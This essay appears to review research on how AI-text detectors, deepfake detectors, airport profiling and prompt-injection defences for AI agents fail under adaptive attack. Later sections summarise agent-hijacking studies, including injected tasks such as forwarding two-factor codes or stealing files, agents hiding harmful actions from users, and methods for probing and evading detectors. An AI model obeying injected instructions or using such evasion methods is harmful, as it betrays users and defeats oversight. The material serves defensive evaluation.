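These results conflict with the imitation test less than they seem to. Jabarian and Imas gave the model a topic and a length and asked for clear, human-like writing, but they didn't give it an author to imitate. Epoch AI's basic condition was similar, and Pangram missed nothing there either. Jabarian and Imas also left out scientific writing, which accounted for 25 of Pangram's 30 missed imitations. StealthGPT rewrites text to sound more human in general, without imitating a particular person.

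Two other differences probably matter less. The audit's tuned thresholds favour the detector, but with a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram still missed only 1.3% to 2.7% of each model's text. The audit also used models and a version of Pangram that were about a year older. Neither test varied their age, so it isn't clear how much that contributed.

Pangram can be nearly flawless on text from ordinary prompts but weak on some imitations. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their figures to last. They describe an arms race between detectors, language models and rewriting tools, and recommend regular public audits similar to bank stress tests.

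### Generators and disguises in RAID

Detectors of the previous generation varied even more. In RAID, Dugan and colleagues held the false-positive rate at 5%. GPTZero caught 99.4% of undisguised text from ChatGPT but 24.8% of text from MPT-30B, an open model. Another detector, RADAR, caught 99.2% of ChatGPT's texts about books but 0.4% of its film reviews.

Small changes in how a model picked its words could also change detection rates greatly. On news articles, Binoculars caught all of GPT-4's output when the model always chose the most likely next word, but only 0.1% of Mistral 7B's when that model chose words at random with a repetition penalty. Binoculars judges a text by how predictable another language model finds it, and random choice and repetition penalties both make text less predictable. Dugan and colleagues also found that detectors did better on the models and genres in their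 training data, to the extent that data was known.

RAID's disguises had very different effects on different detectors. The figures below are miss rates averaged over all the generating models, and the last column gives the highest miss rate under the six disguises for which the paper prints results:

| | No disguise | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Look-alike letters | Worst of six disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
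| Originality.ai | 15% | 3% | 4% | 91% | 91% |
| Binoculars | 20% | 20% | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| RADAR | 29% | 33% | 33% | 41% | 41% |
| GPTZero | 34% | 36% | 39% | 34% | 39% |

On undisguised text, the order from best to worst is Originality.ai, Binoculars, RADAR and GPTZero. Under the worst disguise, the order is reversed. This pattern doesn't always hold, since two weaker detectors in the same comparison did badly in both conditions. But a buyer who chose Originality.ai for its low miss rate on undisguised text would have picked the detector that an attacker could most easily defeat, by swapping in look-alike letters.

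An attacker who guessed wrong about which method would work could also make the text easier to detect. Paraphrasing cut Originality.ai's miss rate from 15% to 3%, possibly because the paraphrasing model's output resembled the detector's training data. Dugan and colleagues suggest that this risk would make it hard to attack an unknown detector in a single attempt.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. RAID's strongest generator is GPT-4, and the detectors have changed since 2024.

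### Models released after the detector

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, note that current detectors generally achieve top scores on older benchmarks, including RAID. They argue that the problem now arises after a detector's release, when people use newer models and rewriting tools that its training data of labelled human and AI text did not include.

Ren and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rewrite scientific abstracts when OpenAI released it in March 2026. Pangram recognised only 34% of the results as written or assisted by AI, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Its performance on GPT-5.4 improved greatly with version 3.3.2 in May. Pangram itself had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text in the same period. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggest that the length of the texts and their own prompt and data may have played a part.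 If so, two careful tests of one detector on one model can disagree because they sampled different conditions.

A prompt written specifically to evade Pangram reduced the detection rate from 96% to 27%, even though Pangram otherwise detected text from the same language model well.

Epoch AI's test used version 3.3.2, which fixed the weakness on GPT-5.4. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested the same version on a wider range of models in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had each of 23 language models condense abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018 to their main points, then expand those points into new abstracts. They ran Pangram on 400 of these rewrites from each model and on 5,000 human abstracts.

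Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human-written texts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta and the newest of the 23 models tested. These miss rates are lenient, because a rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram called it fully human. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. An author trying to avoid detection can easily switch models, but not subjects.

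In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. Judging by Nakajima and Mizuno's figures, Pangram would rarely flag an author who wrote the abstract unaided, but for authors who used AI, the risk of being flagged would vary greatly with the model. Pangram's maker retired version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, and its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer and worse on something else.

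Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to find out when such collapses happen. Detectors trained on text from the model they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites at a 1% false-positive rate. Detectors trained only on text from earlier models by the same company still caught at least 85% of the rewrites from 18 of 20 new models, but they caught only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer.

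Performance held up through most releases and collapsed at a few, rather than declining steadily as a detector aged. The collapses came where the new model's vocabulary differed most from that of its predecessors, a difference that a tester could measure from a sample of the new model's text. Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on the latest GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Updating a detector for a new model can therefore make it miss text from an older model that people still use.

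Ren and colleagues propose to deal with new models by test-time adaptation, which means retraining the detector on the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. In its simplest form the method works as follows:

1. The developer keeps a collection of texts that are certainly human.
2. The detector receives a batch of new texts, some human and some from AI, without labels.
3. Training looks for a boundary that leaves all the known human texts on the human side and as few of the new texts as possible.

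The adapted detector classifies human texts in the batch as human because they resemble the known human ones. AI texts from a new model resemble one another, so the detector can separate them from the human texts without labels. On texts written with the prompt that cut Pangram's detection rate to 27.0%, the adapted detector's rate was 93.3%.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was trained and tested on the same kind of abstracts, while Pangram has to handle every kind of text. The new method also needs enough similar AI texts in a batch to learn from, and there may be too few if a single student uses an unusual model or prompt.

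### Deepfake videos

The performance of fake-video detectors also varies between conditions. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) gathered 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 fakes of similar scenes and ran nine published detectors on them. The detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, an older collection of videos with swapped or manipulated faces.

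The results are given as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The detector PwTF-DVD had an AUC of 92.3% on an earlier benchmark of manipulated faces, but its mean over the generators in DF26 was 61.6%. It reached 92.9% on clips that the generator Wan 2.2 made from text descriptions, but only 26.7% on those from Google's Veo 3.1, which means it usually scored the real video as more likely to be fake than the Veo clip.

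The Veo clips did not include official statements, the type of scene on which PwTF-DVD did best, but that could explain only a small part of the 66-point gap. Here too, different detectors have different weak conditions. GenD-PE, which had the best mean at 72.7%, scored 76.6% on Veo 3.1. Its lowest score, 58.6%, was on the Wan 2.2 clips that PwTF-DVD handled best.

Shykula and colleagues also retrained GenD-PE on fakes from one of the generators, HunyuanVideo 1.5, using official statements for training and the other scenes for testing. Its mean AUC rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and its AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%. But its AUC on LTX 2.3 videos generated from a still image fell from 86.5% to 67.0%, and its lowest AUC for any generator rose only from 65.2% to 65.8%. A developer who tracked only the mean would have missed that retraining made almost no difference against a forger who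 could choose among the generators.

People also do worse in some conditions than in others, but not always the same ones as detectors. In a test with an estimated 118 participants, viewers spotted only 25% of the fake LTX 2.3 clips that started from a still image, although several detectors did comparatively well on these. Viewers spotted 77% of the fakes from Grok Imagine, on which most of the detectors did worse than guessing. Human reviewers might therefore catch some of the fakes that a detector misses.

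Good detectors can narrow the gaps between conditions. In *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), contestants had to recognise artificial background sounds from generators not seen in training. Sounds from TangoFlux were the hardest to detect, but the top entries still detected them well. These entries combined several classifiers and used more varied training data.

### What AUC leaves out

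AUC is popular because it doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold. This is also its main weakness as a measure of security. Write *C*(*f*) for the share of fakes that a detector catches when its threshold gives a false-positive rate of *f*. Then

AUC = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *C*(*f*) d*f*

The AUC is the equally weighted average of the catch rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. A university might tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, but certainly not 50%. The range up to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC, and the rest comes from thresholds the university would never use.

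Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading AUC can be. The first catches no fakes at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates, so its AUC is 0.99. The second catches 60% of fakes without any false alarms but can't tell the other 40% from genuine items, so its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If the user allows a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, the first detector catches no fakes and the second catches 60%.

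In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero's AUC was at least 0.96 in all 24 cells. When they allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the AI text, depending on which model wrote it. When they allowed only 0.5%, it missed all of the AI text. About 0.7% of the human passages apparently scored as high as the AI passages, so no threshold could exclude them without also excluding the AI text.

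Originality.ai's AUC was at least 0.98 in every cell, yet with the threshold at 0.5 it missed 37% of the text from Claude Opus 4 and 3% of the text from Gemini 2.0 Flash. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Originality.ai gave AI-written novel excerpts higher scores than human ones, but many of the excerpts from Claude Opus 4 still scored below 0.5. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés.

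A detector with a low AUC can seem weak but still of some use, even when it catches few fakes at low false-positive rates. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested twelve detectors of AI-generated images on recent material and found AUCs between 0.42 and 0.62. At a false-positive rate of 5%, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes, and at 1% none caught more than 3.8%.

A tester can avoid these problems by fixing the false-positive rate at a level users would accept and reporting the miss rate for each condition. With the false-positive rate limited to 1% across all genres, for example, Originality.ai missed 0.4% of the text from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 13.7% of the text from Claude Opus 4, even though its AUCs for the two models barely differ.

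### One threshold for different groups

Even a fixed false-positive rate is an average over the legitimate inputs in the test. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai at its default setting wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, or 4%. Sixteen of these were fiction. The false-positive rate was 10% for fiction but about 1% for both blogs and scientific writing.

This is unfair to novelists, and it also makes the miss rates harder to interpret. Originality.ai missed 5% of the imitations in fiction and 29% in science. It may be better at telling human from AI writing in fiction than in science, or it may give all fiction higher scores, whoever wrote it. In the second case, a stricter threshold for fiction and a looser one for science would narrow the gap in both error rates. We can't tell which explanation is right from the default verdicts alone. Pangram and GPTZero didn't flag any human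 text in any genre, so the test doesn't show whether their thresholds are stricter than necessary for scientific text.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found such differences on the open web. It applied an open version of Pangram and Binoculars to English web pages from before capable language models existed, so that every flag was a false alarm:

| Human pages wrongly flagged | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
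|---|---|---|
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |

Whether the open Pangram model or Binoculars makes fewer false accusations depends on whose pages they check. The gap between their miss rates also depends on the kind of text. Both caught about 72% of the fully AI-written text in a sample from RAID, but Pangram caught 94% of text that people had written together with a language model, and Binoculars caught 34%.

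The false-positive rate can also drift over time. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on human abstracts from later years, all written before chatbots became widespread. It wrongly flagged 14% of the sentences from 2010 and 27% of those from 2020. The rate rose because scientific prose had changed. Developers face this problem now because they can no longer assume that recent text is human, so the text they know is human gets older every year.

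The user's rule for which verdicts count as accusations has the same effect as a threshold. If the "Mixed" verdicts in the imitation test counted as detections, Pangram's average miss rate would fall from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. This would have added no false positives in that test, because neither detector called a human passage "Mixed". But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate on essays rose about tenfold when "Mixed" verdicts and low-confidence ones counted as evidence of AI.

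A defender who tries to fix every weak condition faces the same trade-off. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, one for each language model, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. Each detector alone had a false-positive rate of about 1%, but together they flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models flagged 0.8%. Its median miss rate across the models was 2.8%, but it missed 33.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. When Nakajima and Mizuno tightened the combined detectors' thresholds to match the single detector's false-positive rate, the combination still missed one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

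## How attackers find weak conditions and create new ones

An attacker has to find a detector's weak condition before using it, and this is easiest with a copy of the detector to test in private. Suppose a student knows that the university uses a detector anyone can buy, and that it misses 8% of AI-written essays. The student asks a chatbot for ten different drafts and runs them through the detector at home. If the drafts pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or 57%. The student then hands in a draft that passed, and a detector without randomness will pass it again. The university sees only that draft and doesn't learn about the other nine.

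Keeping a detector off the market makes private tests harder but doesn't always prevent them. According to a UC San Diego news release, researchers bought a government-surplus Secure 1000 body scanner on eBay. They tested it in a laboratory and found blind spots, which better screening procedures could reduce but not eliminate. Airports had stopped using the scanner in 2013 over privacy concerns, but jails and courthouses were starting to use it.

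An attacker who can't obtain the detector has to probe the live system by sending it inputs and watching how it responds. Probing can take time and money, and it can expose the attacker. A defender can make probing harder, for example by charging for each submission, delaying the answer or closing accounts that trigger too many alarms.

### How tries add up

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, so

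chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A detector with a 1% miss rate protects well against an attacker who gets a single try, but an attacker who gets 69 tries has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

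The picture changes if failure has consequences. Suppose that after each failed try the defender has a chance *d* of stopping the attacker for good. An attacker who keeps going until one side wins succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of evading the detector, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding when each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack. That falls to about 9% when each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack, and to 1% when the first failure always ends it. A border post that arrests the smugglers it catches can therefore tolerate a higher miss rate than a spam filter whose senders can open new accounts for free.

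Tries are often not independent. Resending an unchanged message doesn't help against a detector without randomness, and slightly altered copies tend to pass or fail together. In both cases the formula for *n* tries overstates the attacker's chances. If the attacker learns from each failure, later tries are more likely to succeed, so the formula understates the attacker's chances.

Attackers can also benefit when the results of separate attempts are correlated. If something that got past the detector once will probably get past it again, an attacker can use a harmless probe to learn how a harmful attempt would fare.

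### Learning who gets searched

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) showed how this could work against airport security. In 1999 the US aviation authority introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared data about each passenger with a secret profile of likely terrorists. Airport staff searched the highest-scoring passengers more thoroughly, so passengers could tell whether they had been selected even though the profile was secret.

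A terrorist group could exploit this as follows:

1. The group sends a member on a flight without weapons or explosives.
2. If staff single out that member for a thorough search, the group tries someone else.
3. It continues until one member has taken several flights without such a search.
4. It chooses that member for the attack.

The probes carry little risk, since the police have no reason to arrest a passenger who carries nothing illegal, however high the score.

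Chakrabarti and Strauss suppose that an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks all of them at random, every terrorist faces an 8% chance of a thorough search, and probing reveals nothing useful. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a terrorist whom the profile never flags faces only a 2% chance.

They also assume, without data, that a thorough search catches 75% of armed terrorists and that ordinary screening catches 25%. Let *C* be the chance that the profile flags the terrorist. The chance of an arrest under CAPS is then

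0.75 × 0.02 + 0.75*C* + 0.25(0.98 − *C*) = 0.26 + 0.5*C*

With random selection it is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.29, so CAPS is better only if *C* is above 6%.

| | Chance of an arrest |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 29% |
| CAPS, if the profile flags half of all terrorists | 51% |
| CAPS, if the group has found a member the profile never flags | 26% |

Profiling is three percentage points worse than random selection against a terrorist group that has probed the system enough to find one member it doesn't flag. This can be true even if the profile flags nearly everyone else in the group. A test on terrorists who had not probed the system would make profiling look far better than random selection.

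A member who avoids a thorough search on one flight could still be flagged on the next, because CAPS flagged the highest scores on each flight and the other passengers change. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of probe flights, under several assumptions about how scores are distributed. If a group required four unflagged flights before attacking, CAPS did worse than random selection, and with six the profile was useless. This was true even when terrorists had an average score of 70 out of 100 and other passengers 20. The real scores were confidential, so the simulation can't establish how many probe flights a real group would have needed.

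In *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, Martonosi and Barnett (2006) object that this argument assumes an unlimited supply of recruits and a profile that scores each one independently. If the profile flags each member independently with probability *C*, a group of *n* includes at least one unflagged member with probability 1 − *C*<sup>n</sup>. When *C* is 90%, that probability is 41% for five members and 88% for twenty. But if the intelligence services know that the members are connected, the whole group may get high scores, and extra recruits then do little to raise the chance that someone goes unflagged.

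They also point out that probing can discourage an attack. In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of being on the profile's high-risk list. He would succeed 15% of the time if searched thoroughly and 80% of the time if not, and he won't attack unless his chance of success is at least 25%. If he doesn't probe, his chance is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he probes first, he gives up if he learns that he is on the list, so his overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

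This example depends on the terrorist having no replacement. If the group had two members with independent scores, it would find an unflagged member 64% of the time and succeed 51% of the time, compared with 41% without probing. With different numbers, probing could still discourage a group, as Martonosi and Barnett note.

Both papers favour better ordinary screening for everyone, because passengers cannot avoid it by probing the system. If ordinary screening caught 40% of armed terrorists instead of 25%, the chance of an arrest under random selection would rise from 29% to 43%.

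### Twenty-five tries at five tasks

AI agents, which can send emails or run programs for a user, give an attacker many chances to adapt and try again. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured the effect of both in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025).

The testers used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent works on an ordinary request and encounters data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed, not how often a separate detector misses them. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor.

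CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of user requests from a simulated workplace, one of AgentDojo's four environments. They measured success on other requests they had held back, so an attack couldn't succeed merely by fitting the examples used to develop it. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments (travel, Slack and banking).

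To measure the effect of repetition, CAISI chose five malicious tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- forwarding a two-factor authentication code
- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user would meet that day
- stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% after 25 tries.

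That increase is much smaller than the formula for independent tries would suggest. If every task had a 57% chance of success per try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43<sup>25</sup>, or less than one in a billion. The failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks, or in some of the situations in which the agent met them. The following invented rates reproduce both averages:

| Task | One try | 25 independent tries |
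|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 20% | 99.6% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

An attacker who succeeds only occasionally at task D in one try is almost certain to succeed after many, but repetition doesn't help with task E. A tester who knew only the average of 57% would see neither effect, and putting that average into the formula would overestimate both the danger for task E and the average danger over the five tasks. The formula overestimates the average danger whenever the chance per try varies between tasks, because 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> rises steeply for small *p* and then levels off.

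Other combinations of rates would also fit the two averages, but the real rates did vary widely. The malicious script had a high success rate, and the theft of files had a low one. An attacker who can choose the task would prefer the script, which can enable further attacks. But CAISI warns against ignoring the theft of files, because a single success could do great damage.

The model is now two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison between old and new attacks is more useful. Someone who ran only AgentDojo's existing attacks would have recorded a highest success rate of 11% and missed the new attack that reached 81%.

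### Attacks built for a particular defence

Researchers had found the same problem in image recognition years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The methods came from seven papers published within about a year. They looked for properties that their designers believed altered images had and natural images lacked.

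Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector and broke all ten, with and without access to the detector's inner workings. An attacker could alter pictures without producing the properties that were supposed to reveal the alteration. The detectors had looked effective because earlier tests had not included such pictures.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen, such as a limit on how much an attacker could change a picture. The attacks adjusted each picture over 100 to 10,000 steps. Even within the designers' limits, the original evaluations proved inadequate and the security claims wrong.

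In 2025 Nasr and colleagues found much the same in twelve defences for language models. Some protect against prompt injections and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. They had often tested them on fixed collections of prompts that had worked on earlier models, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

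For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They had three automated methods, one of which trains a language model to write better attacks, and they also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. All of these attackers try something, see how well it works and revise it. The automated attacks had these success rates:

| Type of defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
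|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

By comparison, AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the percentages aren't a ranking of the twelve defences.

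The attacker could see the separate detectors' confidence scores as well as their verdicts, which makes the search easier. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful. A detector would have to flag many legitimate messages to catch them, so moving the threshold would not solve the problem. Adding more detectors didn't stop the attacks either, although Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful against less sophisticated attackers.

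MELON uses a hidden check to detect whether an agent's actions come from an injected instruction. Keeping the check secret helped somewhat, but the attack still succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about it, compared with 95% when the attacker did.

The original papers reported near-zero rates partly because of how designers develop defences. If designers train a model on known attacks and test it on similar ones, they measure how well it handles attacks like those it has already seen. Nasr and colleagues remark that the defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

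### A competition against thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The organisers asked for separate filters to be turned off, so the results concern the models' own resistance.

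Participants made 8,648 successful attacks and breached every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

At a constant 0.5% per try, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 independent tries. But the successes against Opus 4.5 were concentrated, as in CAISI's five tasks. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance, about seven scenarios should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. The difference is probably partly due to participants spreading their attempts unevenly, and presumably some scenarios were also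 much harder than others.

The type of agent mattered too. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that use tools such as email, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% against coding agents. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the rate was 16.2% with screenshots and 8.9% with tools. A tester who knew only the averages for the three settings would have expected Gemini to be weaker with tools.

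The threat model behind these rates favored the participants, who could see the whole conversation before they wrote an attack and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. The test did not include attackers who can adapt over several turns, and they might do better.

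### Practising on another target

An attacker who can't safely probe the target may be able to practise on a different one. To test how well this works, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

The attacks that transferred best were those that had broken the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5. The selection included 44 of them, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

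Dziemian and colleagues suggest that breaking a robust model requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough to break less robust ones. Participants could reuse an attack from one model on another during the competition, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Attacks also did not always work a second time, even on the same model.

Some attacks also transferred between tasks. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers who share what they find can therefore skip most of the search for a working attack.

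The direction in which attacks transfer between models affects what a fixed test can detect. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. If the developer of one of those closed models tested it only on these attacks, they would expect a success rate close to zero, even though participants had breached the model during the competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions particularly for models that have become robust to known attacks, because dedicated attackers can still find new ones.

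### The same web pages before and after adaptation

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on web-browsing agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their mock web pages contain a pop-up that looks harmless but leads to a malicious download, a false sign-in page or a request for permission. Ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm make 180 combinations. They used these against two kinds of agent: a computer-use agent, which sees only screenshots, and a browser-use agent, which also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields.

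The fixed test used the same pages for every defence. In the adaptive test, a language model revised each page for each defence, using feedback from up to ten rounds. The testers then ran the selected page three more times, so that a single lucky run during the search could not determine the result.

| Successful attacks | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adapted | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adapted |
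|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| In-Context Defense | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |
| Average of all defences | 81% | 92% | 78% | 92% |

Without any defence, the fixed pages succeeded 89% of the time against the browser-use agent and 92% against the computer-use agent. Most of the defences not shown in the table made little or no difference to these rates. The averages therefore rise only moderately, which hides how much protection SnapGuard lost.

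SnapGuard had done well on the fixed pages largely because of how they looked. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders in the browser-use agent's screenshots made most of those pages look simple enough to trigger it. Visual simplicity isn't a reliable sign of an attack, because the attacker controls the page's appearance.

The defences kept some of their strengths. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's request, held the adapted attacks to 43% on permission pages for the browser-use agent. In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of careful behaviour, held them to 47% on sign-in pages for the computer-use agent. An attacker who can choose between a download, a sign-in page and a permission request would avoid the one the defence handles best.

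The adapted pages also worked on agents they had not been optimised for. Zhang and colleagues developed the pages against Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. When they reused successful pages on agents running on two other models, average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%, compared with 97% to 98% on the original model. All three models are fairly small, so it is unclear how well the pages would work against a more robust model.

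The testers also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell from 87% to zero for the browser-use agent and from 92% to zero for the computer-use agent. But WARD's false alarm rate on similar pages with harmless pop-ups rose from 1% for both agents to 77% and 39% respectively, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general. The attack test used fixed pages of the kind WARD had trained on, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might still get through.

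### Why the worst tested cell is still optimistic

The worst cell of a fixed grid is a better guide to an attacker's chances than the average, but it usually still understates what an adaptive attacker can achieve. A grid contains only the methods its makers knew and chose to include, and the miss rate in a condition outside the grid can be anything up to 100%. Attackers can create such conditions deliberately, as CAISI's testers and the programs used by Zhang and colleagues did, guided by how the target responded.

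Even for a condition that has been tested, the measured miss rate understates how often an attacker can succeed if they can find out in advance which inputs will get through. Suppose a detector misses 12% of the paraphrased essays in a benchmark. A student who can privately check drafts against the detector will keep paraphrasing until one passes, and the chance of finding at least one such draft can be close to 100%.

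If developers train a detector on a published benchmark, its miss rate in the benchmark's worst cell may fall from one version to the next while an attacker with a new method evades detection as often as before.

These arguments apply to attackers who can adapt. Whether real criminals bother to is a separate question. For an attacker who gets one try with a known method, the detector's score in its worst tested condition may be an accurate estimate of its performance, or even too pessimistic.

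Adaptive tests come closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but they can also miss weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

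## When average performance still matters

Researchers who study real crime doubt that many attackers find and exploit a detector's weakest condition. If they are right, a defender who ignores the average may spend resources guarding against rare attacks and do worse against common ones.

### Attacks have to pay on average

Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, though many neglect basic precautions. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that this would be hard to explain if attackers exploited every weak point. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Criminals who target many people must profit overall, so they leave many weak points alone.

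Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that for attacks to be profitable, the average gain per attempt has to exceed the average cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. For example, a thief with a stolen bank password still needs a "mule" to receive the money and send it on in a way the bank can't reverse. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

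The search for victims is itself a detection problem, and the attacker is the one who suffers from false positives. Suppose a share *d* of all targets is profitable. The attacker picks targets by some visible sign, which a share *t* of the profitable targets and a share *f* of the others have. If at least a share *T* of the attacks must pay off, then for small *d* and *T* the sign has to satisfy roughly

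*t* / *f* ≥ *T* / *d*

If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to break even, the sign used to pick targets must be about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Herley notes that mammograms, after decades of work, achieve a ratio of about 14.5. An attacker with an equally good sign would lose money unless at least roughly one target in 280 was profitable, even if the targets were poorly defended.

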